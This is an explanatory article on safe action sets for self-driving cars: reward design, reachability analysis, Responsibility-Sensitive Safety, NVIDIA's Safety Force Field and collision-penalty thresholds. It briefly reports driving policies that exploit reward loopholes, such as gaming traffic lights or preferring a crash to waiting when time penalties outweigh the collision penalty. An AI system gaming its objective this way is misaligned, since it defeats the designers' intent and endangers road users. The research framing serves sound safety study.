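# The safe action space in autonomous driving, and what safety terms in the reward function do to it

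## How a driving policy chooses actions and learns from rewards

Several times a second, a self-driving car chooses whether to brake, hold its speed or accelerate, and how to steer. The actions that leave it able to avoid a collision, whatever the traffic may reasonably do, make up the safe action space of that situation, which most papers call the safe action set. Many researchers now use a reward to train the software that chooses the action. The reward is a numerical score that rises when the car makes progress and falls when it collides or comes close to colliding. Researchers disagree about whether training with such a score makes the car choose safe actions, and about how many safe actions the car stops using as a result.

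### From sensors to steering

A car is driving along a city street at 10 metres per second (36 km/h). A delivery van blocks half of its lane, and another car is approaching from the opposite direction. In the classical design described in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026), four modules handle this in sequence. Perception uses sensor data to detect the van and the oncoming car, estimate their positions and velocities, and mark the drivable area. Prediction forecasts where the oncoming car will be over the next several seconds. Planning uses the forecast to generate a path and the speeds along it, such as a stop behind the van or a pass around it. Control converts the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands. The cycle then repeats with new sensor data.

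This division makes faults easier to find, and engineers can replace one module without touching the others. Its weakness is in the interfaces between modules, because a perception module can score well on detection and still make errors exactly where the planner needs accuracy. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) presents end-to-end driving as a response to that problem. Engineers still build the system from components, but they train them together, with the final driving behaviour as the target. The industry has not settled on one design. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs onboard software at the robotaxi company Waymo, argued that competitors' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems introduces risks, because even the best models make things up and a car cannot undo a bad manoeuvre. Waymo has a commercial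 interest in that argument, but his point about undoing manoeuvres applies to any design.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025) divides a driving policy's actions into manoeuvres such as "change lane left" or "yield", direct commands such as a steering angle and an acceleration, and whole trajectories. Manoeuvres are easy to interpret but coarse, and abrupt switches between them can make the ride jerky. Direct commands give fine control but are harder to learn, and trajectories are a compromise between manoeuvres and direct commands.

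*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) uses two of these forms in one simulator. The first policy picks one of twelve commands at each step, each combining one of four values of forward jerk with one of three values of sideways jerk. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes. The second policy outputs a new four-second trajectory twice a second, and a conventional controller steers the car along it. The choice of form affects what "safe" can mean. A collision seldom happens during the 0.3 seconds that a jerk command lasts, so the command's safety depends on what the car can still do afterwards, whereas a four-second trajectory around the van may include the whole accident.

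### State, policy, reward and value

In reinforcement learning, the *state* is the situation on which the decision depends: the positions and speeds of the car, the van and the oncoming vehicle, the shape of the road, and the traffic lights. The car has only an observation of the state, which may be incomplete because the van may hide a pedestrian. The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps this observation to an action or to a probability for each action. After every step, the training program scores what just happened with a single number, the *reward*.

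One step's reward says little, because pulling out around the van looks fine until the oncoming car arrives. Training therefore aims at the *return*, the sum of the rewards over the whole drive. Most implementations shrink later rewards by a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Rowe and colleagues set the discount factor γ to 0.999 for training runs of about 67 steps, or 20 seconds. A penalty at the end of such a run still counts at about 94 percent of its full value. If γ were 0.9, it would count at less than 0.1 percent, so a collision 20 seconds ahead would hardly affect what the policy learns now.

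The *value function* gives the return that a policy can expect, on average, from a given state onward. The action-value function, or Q function, gives the expected return if the car first takes a particular action and then follows the policy. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016), in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, explain that Q is appealing because it reduces the entire future to a score for the present action. For the car behind the van, Q for "pull out" averages over the many cases in which the gap is large enough and the few in which the oncoming driver speeds up. Q for "wait" averages over outcomes that are all similar and slightly slow. The policy chooses the action with the better average, even if that action's worst case is far worse.

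### Three ways to obtain a policy

In reinforcement learning, the policy improves by trial and error. It acts and collects rewards, and an algorithm adjusts the network to make actions that led to higher returns more probable. Almost all of this happens in simulation, where crashes do no real harm and the policy can learn from as many as it needs. A popular variant is self-play, in which copies of one policy control all or most of the vehicles on the road, so the surrounding traffic becomes more skilled as the policy improves. *CounterPlay* (2026) cites 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving for Gigaflow, an influential self-play system, and Rowe and colleagues trained a small network for 25 billion steps in one day on eight processors.

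Imitation learning does not use a reward. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, trains the network on recordings of human drivers to output what the human did in each situation. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that people do not drive consistently. One driver waits behind the van and another goes, and a network that fits both recordings imperfectly makes small errors that can add up. These errors carry the car into situations that no recording covers, where the network's output is least reliable. Rowe and colleagues regard this as a structural limit that more data alone does not remove. To address it, they train a first policy by reinforcement learning, with exact positions as input, and then train a second, camera-based network to imitate it in the situations that the second network itself gets into. The second network never receives a reward, but the reward used to train the first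 policy still shapes its behaviour.

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from recorded human driving and looks for a reward function under which that driving would be a good choice. If drivers regularly take three seconds longer to leave an extra metre beside a parked van, the recordings are evidence of how they trade time against clearance. A widely used version, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, allows for drivers who usually but not always take the better option. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) report in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* that researchers have used the approach to learn complete rewards, single terms, or only the weights between terms. It needs a lot of computing power and varied recordings.

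### The reward as a weighted sum

Driving has several aims that conflict, while the learning algorithm needs one number. The usual solution is to score each aim separately, multiply each score by a weight and add up the results. Abouelazm and colleagues write it with four groups of terms:

reward = w₁ × safety + w₂ × progress + w₃ × comfort + w₄ × traffic rules

Progress terms reward speed along the route or reaching the destination. Comfort terms penalize harsh acceleration and jerk. The simpler form of safety term penalizes collisions. The other form penalizes risk before a collision happens, for instance when the time to collision (the time until two vehicles would meet if neither changed course or speed) falls below a threshold. In *Mining the Long Tail* (2025), the penalty grows quadratically once another road user is closer than a set margin. The two forms affect the policy differently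 because only a closeness penalty applies when the car passes narrowly around another vehicle without touching it.

Rowe and colleagues publish their whole reward. The table gives its main terms at the "careful-driver" setting that they use after training.

| Term | When it applies | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | The car hits another vehicle | −(3.0 + 0.1 × speed in m/s) |
| Off-road | The car leaves the drivable area | −3.0 |
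| Red light | The car runs a red light | −1.0 |
| Comfort | At each step, for each limit exceeded (acceleration of 3 m/s² forwards or sideways, jerk of 5 m/s³) | −0.05 |
| Progress | Per second of driving along the lane at more than 2.5 m/s | +0.0025 |
| Goal | The car comes within 5 m of its destination | +1 |

A weight works as an exchange rate, and only the ratios between weights matter: doubling all of them leaves the ranking of policies as it was. Suppose that the oncoming car drifts towards the centre line and the policy can brake harder than 3 m/s² for a second and a half. That is five steps, and the comfort term charges 0.25. A collision at 10 m/s would cost 4, and because the simulator then halts the car it would also forfeit the goal bonus of 1. Hard braking therefore raises the expected return only if it lowers the probability of a collision by more than 0.25/5, or five percentage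 points. Raise the collision coefficient from 3 to 6 and the threshold falls to about three points. It gets smaller with every further increase and never reaches zero. (The calculation counts the collision penalty once and ignores the small terms. Braking gently and early avoids the comfort charge altogether, so the same reward also favours a policy that reacts sooner.)

The weights affect behaviour strongly enough that designers can use them to control how a policy drives. Rowe and colleagues draw new weights for each simulated car at the start of each run, with the collision coefficient anywhere between 0 and 3, and give the network those weights as an input. One network can then drive cautiously or aggressively on request. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained policies in a similar way on the map of a real city and confirmed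 that the method produces the intended range of styles. But because parts of the reward sum were missing or badly designed, their policies also exploited a loophole at traffic lights and had no incentive to stop at stop signs.

Putting more weight on safety can make a policy drive worse. In *Learning-based Autonomous Oversteer Control and Collision Avoidance* (2025), a policy must recover a skidding car and avoid an obstacle. Raising the safety weight from 0.8 to 1.2, with the other weights fixed, lowered the success rate, which the paper tentatively attributes to excessive caution. Halving the progress weight also lowered the success rate. In *Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer* (2025), a policy trained on safety terms alone scored 72.0 on a composite driving metric. Adding a progress term raised the score to 82.4, and adding comfort terms as well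 raised it to 85.3. Some of that gain is automatic because the metric itself gives credit for progress and comfort.

There is no accepted method for setting the weights. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) trains two networks of identical design, one with a collision coefficient of 0.5 and few other terms, the other with a coefficient of 3.0 and nearly the full list of terms. For *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) asked teams how they had chosen their published driving rewards. All eight that answered had adjusted the weights or terms by hand until the trained policy looked satisfactory. A reward tuned this way suits the algorithm and test scenes used to tune it, and nobody knows how it will perform with others.

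### A price, a cap or a filter

A safety term lowers the reward for dangerous actions, but the policy may still choose one if the expected gain exceeds the penalty. A cost limit measures danger separately from the reward, and the policy must maximise its return while keeping the average total danger below a ceiling. A safety filter, which sits outside the learned policy, checks each proposed action and replaces it if it would leave the car unable to avoid a later failure. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed an early division of this kind for driving, in which a learned part sets the car's aims and a planner applies fixed constraints that learning cannot change. Knox and colleagues criticise existing rewards but accept trading real outcomes against each other. They argue that, with correct weights, rewarding fuel savings would have a negligible effect on how often the car crashes.

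The claim in dispute is that a safety penalty in the reward makes the car too cautious and still leaves it able to crash. This claim combines objections from different sources. *LA-RL* (2025) says that the common combination of a speed reward and a collision penalty may produce overly conservative driving. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that learning optimises an average over many drives, which a very rare accident barely changes. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) extends that objection to limits on expected cost, which can also permit rare catastrophic failures as long as the expected cost stays below the limit. If a policy's effective action set is the set of actions it will actually choose after training, the claim is that this set lacks many safe actions and contains some unsafe ones. These can both be true of one policy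 because the penalty discourages actions according to their estimated average risk. It can deter the car from a tight pass that it could have abandoned at any moment, while still allowing an action that nearly always ends well but occasionally leaves no way to avoid a crash.

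## Which actions count as safe, and how the set is computed

To find out whether a policy has given up safe actions or kept unsafe ones, researchers need a definition of "safe" that does not depend on the reward. Checking only that the car hits nothing before its next decision is too weak, because an action can pass when a crash is already unavoidable. Suppose a car that makes a decision every half second is driving at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary truck 25 metres ahead, and can brake at no more than 6 m/s². Every action passes the check, because the car cannot reach the truck within half a second. But the car needs 33 metres to stop, so even if it brakes fully now, it will hit the truck at 10 m/s. If it continued at 20 m/s, the check would first reject an action when the truck was about 10 metres away, more than a second after the crash had become unavoidable.

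Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, makes the same point about mobile robots. A robot that is still some distance from an obstacle may already be unable to avoid it because of the robot's speed or orientation, or because of a moving object nearby.

### From failures to safe actions

Oh and colleagues use four steps to build a definition that accounts for the car's later options. They start with the *failure set*, the states that must never occur. A margin function g marks these states with negative values. For the car and the truck, g can be the gap between them, which becomes negative when they overlap.

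A *controlled-invariant set* is a set of states in which the car can remain forever by choosing suitable actions. Every state in the set must have at least one action whose possible next states, however improbable, are all in the set. The states in which the car is stopped short of the truck form such a set, because the car can keep its brakes on. The states with a gap of at least 10 metres do not, because a car 12 metres from the truck at 20 m/s leaves that set within half a second, whatever it does.

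Many controlled-invariant sets may avoid all failures. Merging two of them gives another one, since the car can always follow the plan that belongs to the set it is in, so there is a largest. Oh and colleagues write it Ω\*, and *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives its other common name, the viability kernel. It contains every state from which the car can still avoid failure for ever. The last step defines the safe action set of a state s as the actions that are certain to keep the car inside Ω\*:

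safe actions in s = { a : every possible next state after a lies in Ω\* }

This formula covers only one step, like the collision check, but Ω\* already accounts for the whole future. A single disastrous outcome, however improbable, excludes the action, whereas the Q function averages over outcomes. Excluding actions this strictly works only if the model limits what can happen. Krasowski (2024) points out in *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning* that only probabilistic guarantees are possible if disturbances follow an unbounded probability distribution.

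Under this definition, an action can be safe without being sensible. Stopping dead on an empty road is safe, for example, so the policy needs some other standard for choosing among the safe actions. Oh and colleagues rely on this separation between determining which actions are safe and choosing among them in their theorem about learning under a safety filter. Once the car has left Ω\*, the set of safe actions is empty, and the car can only try to make the crash less severe.

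The term "safe set" has two meanings in this literature. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it means all states that currently meet the safety constraint, including some from which every available control input eventually leads to a violation. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* uses the term only for states that are safe given the limits of the control system, and calls the larger set the "constraint set".

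### The set for a car approaching a stationary truck

Now put the truck 45 metres away. The car is still travelling at 20 m/s. It can brake at up to 6 m/s² and accelerate at up to 3 m/s², and the policy picks a new acceleration a every half second. Assume for the moment that there is no way round the truck. The best that the car can do after any action is then to brake fully, so an action is safe if the distance covered during the step plus the stopping distance afterwards fits into the gap:

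10 + 0.125a + (20 + 0.5a)² / 12 ≤ 45

The first two terms give the distance covered in half a second, and the third is the stopping distance from the new speed. At constant speed (a = 0), the car needs 10 + 33.3 = 43.3 metres, which leaves 1.7 metres to spare. At full acceleration it needs 48.9 metres, which is more than it has. The safe action set runs from −6 to about 0.92 m/s², roughly three quarters of the car's acceleration range.

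| Gap at 20 m/s | Safe accelerations (m/s²) | Share of the car's range |
|---|---|---|
| 49 m or more | −6 to 3 | 100% |
| 47 m | −6 to 2.0 | 89% |
| 45 m | −6 to 0.92 | 77% |
| 40 m | −6 to −1.9 | 46% |
| 35 m | −6 to −4.9 | 12% |
| Less than 33.3 m | none | 0% |

At a steady 20 m/s, the safe set shrinks from every acceleration to none in about 0.8 seconds, less than two decision intervals. With 45 metres to go, a speed increase of about 15 km/h has a similar effect. Every acceleration is safe at 19 m/s. At 21 m/s the car must brake at 1.2 m/s² or harder, at 23 m/s it must brake at 5.5 m/s² or harder, and above 23.2 m/s no action prevents the crash.

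Small errors therefore matter most when the car is close to the limit. If the sensors measure a gap of 45 metres but the truck is 43 metres away, the car must already brake slightly, although speeding up still counts as safe at the measured distance. If a wet road reduces the maximum braking to 4 m/s², the stopping distance rises to 50 metres, and a car 45 metres from the truck can no longer stop in time, even if the policy has made no mistake.

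Allowing the car to steer has the opposite effect and enlarges the set. If the next lane is free and the car can accelerate sideways at 6 m/s², it can move over by 2 metres in about 0.8 seconds, which takes 16 metres of road (not counting the room it needs to straighten up). When the model includes that manoeuvre, full acceleration at 45 metres becomes a safe action, even though the road and the truck are the same.

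### Computing the set when there is no formula

The truck example has a simple formula because one escape manoeuvre, full braking, is always the best. In general, a program has to search for Ω\*. The classical method works backwards from the failures. The program divides the possible states into cells and removes the failures. It then removes every state from which no action is certain to keep the car among the remaining states, and repeats this until a round removes nothing. With half-second steps, the state of a car travelling at 20 m/s and 25 metres from the truck is removed in the fourth round, because even under full braking the car crashes during its fourth step.

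*Using control synthesis to generate corner cases* (2018), a case study on autonomous driving, describes this computation as a game. The car chooses its control input, an opponent chooses the disturbance, and Ω\* consists of the states from which the car can win against any opponent. A supervisor can then look up which inputs are allowed in each state and stop an existing controller from using any others.

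For continuous states, engineers use Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis. It computes a value function V(s), the smallest margin the car will have from state s onward if it takes the best possible actions under the worst possible disturbances. In the truck example, V is the gap minus the stopping distance: 11.7 metres at a gap of 45 metres, and −8.3 metres at a gap of 25. Ω\* is the set of states where V is not negative, and an action is safe if it cannot make V negative.

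The difficulty is that the computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables, as *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) notes. With 100 grid points per variable, a grid over gap and speed has 10,000 cells. A grid for two cars, each with two position coordinates, a heading and a speed, has 10¹⁶. Oh and colleagues put the practical limit at six continuous variables. *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* (Li, Fiaschi and colleagues, 2026) states that methods for splitting a large problem into smaller ones work for many single vehicles but do not carry over to road users in general, because safety then depends on the positions and speeds of all of them together.

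Derajić therefore trains neural networks on solutions computed in advance, so that a robot can look up safety values while it moves. Because V can never be larger than the present margin, it equals that margin minus a correction that is zero or positive, and the network learns only the correction (in the truck example, the stopping distance). A position inside a detected obstacle therefore never counts as safe, however inaccurate the network is. Outside detected obstacles there is no such guarantee, and a correction that is too small would make a state look safe even when a collision is unavoidable. In simulations and experiments with ground and aerial robots, the learned values prevented collisions better than purely geometric and hand-designed methods, especially with short planning horizons and moving obstacles. The dissertation also replaces the grid with a search over extreme control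 inputs, which extends the approach to systems with up to 13 state variables.

A car can also check individual actions without computing Ω\*. It simulates the proposed action followed by a fallback such as full braking, and accepts the action if the simulation ends in a state known to be safe, such as a standstill. The predictive safety filters that *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* describes search for a backup trajectory instead of always using the same fallback. The condition on the final state is essential, because a check that only looked for collisions during two seconds of full braking would pass a car 30 metres from the truck. After those two seconds, the car would be 2 metres from the truck, still moving at 8 m/s, and would need another 5.3 metres to stop.

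Checks of this kind find only part of the safe action set, because they reject an action whenever the chosen fallback fails, even if a swerve would have saved the car. *Maximal Controlled Invariant-MPC* (2026) distinguishes states known to be safe, states known to be unsafe, and states in between, from which the system may recover or fail depending on how the controller acts. Treating all the in-between states as unsafe prevents accidents but also removes safe actions.

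Control barrier functions, another common tool, can remove safe actions even when the designer knows Ω\* exactly. A barrier function is positive inside a known safe set, and the controller must keep its value from falling too quickly. Suppose the designer uses V from the truck example as the barrier and allows its value to fall by at most half in each step. With 45 metres to go, the car must then brake at 2.4 m/s² or harder, although the exact set would allow it to accelerate a little. In exchange, the car approaches the limit smoothly and does not have to brake fully at the last moment.

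### What other road users might do

Defining a usable set of safe actions requires assumptions about how other people drive, because no action is safe if other road users might do anything. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) gives the example of a car on a multi-lane road with other cars ahead, behind and on both sides. Nothing the car in the middle does can ensure that none of the others will hit it. Such situations occur on every motorway with more than two lanes, so a car can avoid them only by staying in the parking lot.

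The most cautious assumption is that other road users may do anything physically possible. The *reachable set* of a road user at a future moment contains every position it could reach by then, given limits on its acceleration and steering. An action is safe if it leaves the car an escape plan that stays clear of all these sets. The sets grow quickly. If an oncoming car travels at 10 m/s and can speed up or slow down at 3 m/s², its possible positions along the road span 3 metres after one second and 27 metres after three, before any steering. Li and colleagues (2026) report that programs can compute such sets in real time, but only for short horizons, because the usual methods overestimate the sets and the excess accumulates. Krasowski, who uses reachable sets to verify actions while the car is driving, warns that if the specification is too loose, standing still may be the only action the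 program can verify at an urban intersection.

Probabilistic prediction lets more actions count as safe. The planner keeps clear of the area that the other car will occupy with, for example, 99.9 percent probability, or it accepts an action if the estimated probability of a collision stays below a limit. The safe action set then depends on the chosen limit and on how accurate the probabilities are. Small risks also add up over many decisions. If the limit is one in a million per decision and the car makes two decisions a second, using the full limit each time, the probability of a collision is about 0.7 percent per hour. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues think that society will accept at most one fatality per billion hours of driving. Not every collision is fatal, but this collision rate is about seven million times that fatality rate.

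The remaining option is to assume that other people drive reasonably and to define what that means. Most human drivers rely on this assumption, and two companies have defined it mathematically.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at the driving-technology company Mobileye based the limits in their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), on tort law. Tort law requires drivers to exercise reasonable care, and drivers in turn make reasonable assumptions about the worst that others will do. RSS turns one interpretation of this duty into formulas that express five rules: do not hit the car in front, do not cut in recklessly, do not insist on your right of way, take care where you cannot see, and avoid any accident that you can avoid without causing another. RSS guarantees that the car will never cause an accident as long as the sensors are right, but the car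 may still be in an accident that it did not cause.

The rule about the car in front gives a minimum following distance:

d = v_r ρ + ½ a_acc ρ² + (v_r + ρ a_acc)² / (2 b_rear) − v_f² / (2 b_front)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear car and the front car, and ρ is the rear car's response time. In the worst case, the front car brakes at b_front while the rear car keeps accelerating at a_acc for the response time, then brakes at b_rear or harder. The minimum distance is the distance the rear car covers before it stops minus the distance the front car covers, or zero if the result is negative.

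Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, the rear car accelerates at 3 m/s² during a response time of 0.5 seconds, and the front car brakes at 8 m/s². If the rear car then brakes at 4 m/s², the minimum distance is 10.4 + 57.8 − 25 = 43.2 metres, or 2.2 seconds of driving. If it brakes at 6 m/s², the distance falls to 23.9 metres, or 1.2 seconds. With rear braking kept at 6 m/s², doubling the response time to one second raises the distance from 23.9 to 40.6 metres. Changing only the front car's assumed braking, from 8 to 10 m/s², raises it from 23.9 to 28.9 metres. If the front car could stop instantly, the distance would be 48.9 metres, the same gap at which every acceleration became safe in the stationary truck example.

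RSS restricts the car's actions only when it is closer to the car in front than the minimum distance, which counts as a dangerous situation. During the response time, the rear car may still do anything up to an acceleration of a_acc. After that, it must brake at b_rear or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car which follows this rule never hits the one in front, provided that the front car does not brake harder than b_front or roll backwards. When several cars are nearby, the program computes a maximum acceleration for each separately and applies the lowest. This takes little computation, and it works because RSS never requires a car to speed up for someone approaching from behind, a requirement that could conflict with having to brake for someone in front.

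Under RSS, two cars that meet head-on in one lane must both brake, and the one on the wrong side is expected to brake harder. Suppose the car in the delivery-van example pulls out at 10 m/s while the oncoming car approaches at the same speed. If the response time and acceleration are the same as before, and the overtaking car brakes at 6 m/s² and the oncoming car at 3 m/s², the minimum safe distance is about 44 metres. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies the rules for both directions of travel, each in isolation.

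Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the proofs are only as reliable as their parameters. Assuming that the front car may brake harder covers more of what real drivers do, but it makes the autonomous car more defensive, and with an extreme value, traffic could no longer flow. They want regulators to set the values.

### NVIDIA's Safety Force Field

*An Introduction to the Safety Force Field* (Nistér, Lee and colleagues, 2019) describes NVIDIA's alternative. Every road user has a *safety procedure*, which for a car means braking firmly to a stop while holding its course. Its *claimed set* is all the places and times it could occupy while stopping, whether it follows that procedure, brakes as hard as it physically can, or does something in between. Before two claimed sets overlap, each road user must carry out its safety procedure or do something at least as good. To find which actions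 are at least as good, the software calculates how each combination of steering and acceleration would change the overlap. A lead car may carry on, because braking would not reduce its overlap with the car behind it. A car that someone is about to cut off may brake or steer away.

The calculation produces a plot of the safe action set, with steering on one axis and acceleration on the other. NVIDIA's *DriveWorks SDK Reference* documents a display of this kind, with safe controls in green and unsafe ones in red.

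Like RSS, the Safety Force Field rules out collisions only if everyone obeys it. It treats steering and braking together, which Nistér and colleagues call important in some cases. In dense traffic, a car often has to move diagonally into a lane before either its lengthways or its sideways distance from the car behind is sufficient. A method that checks the two distances separately and requires at least one to be sufficient would forbid this. RSS includes the response time in its minimum distance, whereas the Safety Force Field leaves each manufacturer to add a margin for its own system's delay. For two cars at 20 m/s that brake at 6 and 8 m/s², the claimed sets touch at a gap of 8.3 metres before any such margin, compared with a minimum gap of 23.9 metres under RSS.

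The NVIDIA scheme allows for measurement uncertainty by using the unfavourable end of each measurement's confidence interval. It also assumes that hidden road users are present where they could reasonably be, such as behind the parked van. It can compute the acceptable controls separately from each of three perception systems and allow only those that are acceptable under at least two.

### A standard for reasonable assumptions

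Both schemes need numerical assumptions about what other road users may reasonably do. The engineering association IEEE (2022) published the standard IEEE 2846 in April 2022 and lists it as active. The standard specifies the minimum set of assumptions a developer must consider in given scenarios. An amendment, 2846a, adds scenarios and types of road user. Its approved draft was on sale in May 2026, with the formal edition planned for that summer (IEEE, 2026). The working group's eight voting members include Waymo, Zoox and NVIDIA. The group has also issued a guide, IEEE 3321, on applying the assumptions and on finding and checking numerical values for them.

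According to the working group's page, IEEE's *WG: VT/ITS/ADS Behavioral Safety*, the standard does not cover errors in perception and prediction or guarantee overall safety. *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024) adds that the standard covers only a minimum set of assumptions about motion and leaves regulators or manufacturers to refine them. If one manufacturer assumes that cars ahead will brake at no more than 8 m/s² and another allows for 10 m/s², their minimum following distances at 20 m/s differ by 5 metres.

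Li and colleagues also object that the standard does not prescribe how the automated car itself should behave, and does not ensure that two conforming cars are safe with each other. Two automated cars can each be safe among human drivers but unsafe together, for instance if one brakes harder than the other expects any car to brake. Their paper compares this to two points that each lie within a distance δ of a third but can be as much as 2δ apart.

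### One gap, several verdicts

If a car follows another at 30 metres and both are travelling at 20 m/s, whether the following car may keep its speed depends on how a safe action is defined.

| Definition of safe | Gap required | Verdict at 30 m |
|---|---|---|
| No contact in the next half second | Under 1 m | Safe |
| Safety Force Field, without a margin for delay (braking: rear 6, front 8 m/s²) | 8.3 m | Safe |
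| RSS, rear 6, front 8 m/s² | 23.9 m | Safe |
| RSS, rear 6, front 10 m/s² | 28.9 m | Safe |
| RSS, rear 4, front 8 m/s² | 43.2 m | Dangerous |
| RSS, rear 6 m/s², front car can stop instantly | 48.9 m | Dangerous |

The safe action set therefore always depends on the model of the car, the horizon and the assumptions about other road users, and so does any measurement of what a reward does to a policy. If a policy always stays 40 metres behind the car in front at this speed, it is giving up safe actions by the 23.9-metre standard but is too close by the 43.2-metre one. A researcher who reports that a policy is too cautious, or that it takes unsafe actions, has to state which set they used.

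## The case for putting safety in the objective, as a penalty or a cost limit

To compute a safe action set, researchers must first decide how hard the car in front can brake, how quickly other drivers react and where a hidden pedestrian might be. If they put safety in the objective instead, they can leave out most of these decisions. They specify which outcomes are bad and how bad they are, and the policy learns during training which actions lead to those outcomes. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* that a fixed set of constraints, rules or models can hardly capture the variety of open-world driving. For example, Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2026) note in *DriveVLM-RL* that a formula based on distance may give the same result for a pedestrian standing on the pavement and one stepping onto the road, although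 the car has to respond to them differently.

A learned policy can also handle interaction with other drivers. A car joining a motorway in dense traffic needs somebody to make room, and a safety check based on worst-case behaviour from every driver may never find an acceptable gap. A policy that has merged many thousands of times in simulation has learned how often others yield, and how to drop back when they do not. The objective also accounts for uncertainty, because the expected return weights each outcome by its probability. The policy can improve with more experience, whereas a formula remains limited by its parameters.

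### How large a collision penalty has to be

If the penalty for a crash is too small, the reward for progress can outweigh it. When the outcome of every action is certain, a large enough penalty prevents this, and a short calculation gives the minimum size.

Suppose that the ordinary reward at each step lies between r_min and a positive r_max, a range of D = r_max − r_min. A drive lasts at most H steps, and a crash ends it with a penalty P. The crash that is hardest to outweigh comes at the very end, after the car has collected the highest reward at every step. The return of that drive is

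r_max (1 − γᴴ)/(1 − γ) − γᴴP

The first part is the sum of H discounted rewards, and the second is the penalty, which discounting has reduced by the factor γᴴ. The worst safe drive collects the lowest reward at every step:

r_min (1 − γᴴ)/(1 − γ)

The crashing drive scores lower than this, and therefore lower than every safe drive, if

P > D(1 − γᴴ) / ((1 − γ)γᴴ)

With a reward range of 2, a discount factor of 0.99 and 250 steps (25 seconds at ten steps per second), the penalty must exceed about 2,270. The table gives the threshold for other cases with the same reward range.

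| Length of the drive | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 steps | 131 | 103 |
| 250 steps | 2,270 | 568 |
| 500 steps | 30,200 | 1,300 |

Without discounting, a penalty of 500 would be enough for 250 steps, because the total rewards of two drives of that length cannot differ by more than 500. Most of the 2,270 is therefore needed to offset discounting, which reduces a penalty 250 steps ahead to 8 percent of its value.

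Hu and colleagues derive a similar condition, but their H is the longest time that can pass between the moment when a crash becomes unavoidable and the crash itself. They also let the safe drive continue for ever at the lowest reward, and they include a term for what they call fear. Fear is a running estimate that combines the predicted probability of a safety violation with the uncertainty of the model making the prediction. They set the penalty to

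P = D/(γᴴ(1 − γ)) + λ/γᴴ − r_max/(1 − γ)

where λ is the weight on fear. If λ and r_min are both zero, this is the same as the threshold above. If rewards run from −1 to 1 and λ is zero, the result for 250 steps is about 2,370. The additional 100 covers the losses that a safe car could go on making after the crash has ended the other drive.

With their meaning of H, much smaller penalties can be enough. In the stationary truck example, a car travelling at 20 m/s needs at most seven half-second steps of full braking to stop, so an unavoidable crash happens within seven steps. For H = 7, the penalty has to be about 15 if rewards run from 0 to 2, and about 115 if they run from −1 to 1. Both ranges are equally wide, but the second needs a larger penalty because a safe car can lose points at every step, and a crash would end those losses.

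Under this condition, the best policy never leaves Ω\*, the set of states from which the car can still avoid every failure. Any action that leaves Ω\* leads to a crash within H steps and scores lower than any safe alternative. The policy therefore stays inside the safe action set without anyone having computed it. The penalty applies only when the car crashes, so it doesn't deter the car from any action in that set. This is the strongest theoretical argument for a plain collision penalty, but it assumes that outcomes are certain and that training finds the best policy. When outcomes are uncertain, an action that causes a crash once in 10,000 attempts lowers the expected return by only a ten-thousandth of the penalty. For a penalty of 2,270, that is 0.23, which a small gain in progress can outweigh.

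Hu and colleagues trained their method on 400 traffic scenes recorded by Waymo and tested it on another 100. On the test scenes the policy collided in 8.8 percent of drives, compared with 21.2 percent for a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. When the other vehicles behaved in deliberately risky ways, the collision rates were 13.2 and 43.8 percent. Average speed was about 5 percent lower in both conditions. During training, a second policy took over whenever predicted fear exceeded a threshold, and the first policy learned from these takeovers, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from the penalty itself. The proof assumes the best policy, and the remaining collisions show that a network trained on a few hundred scenes can be far from it.

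### Penalising risk before the crash

Even with a collision penalty, a policy may get more reward by hitting an obstacle than by waiting. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2025) describes a car whose lane is blocked by a single stationary object. A human driver would wait for as long as necessary. But if the reward function penalises lost time, the total penalty for waiting can exceed the collision penalty. With a time penalty of 0.1 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, for example, the total penalty for waiting forever is 10, so driving into the object gives a higher return whenever the collision penalty is below 10.

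Increasing the penalty may help, but Abouelazm and colleagues think that it leaves the underlying problem unsolved, because a penalty that applies only on impact does not distinguish between the actions that come before it. They stop penalising drives that run out of time, and they add a graded risk term that charges the car at every step according to how close it is to others:

risk = 1 / [1 + ((x − cₓ)/rₓ)ᵐ + ((y − c_y)/r_y)ⁿ]⁴

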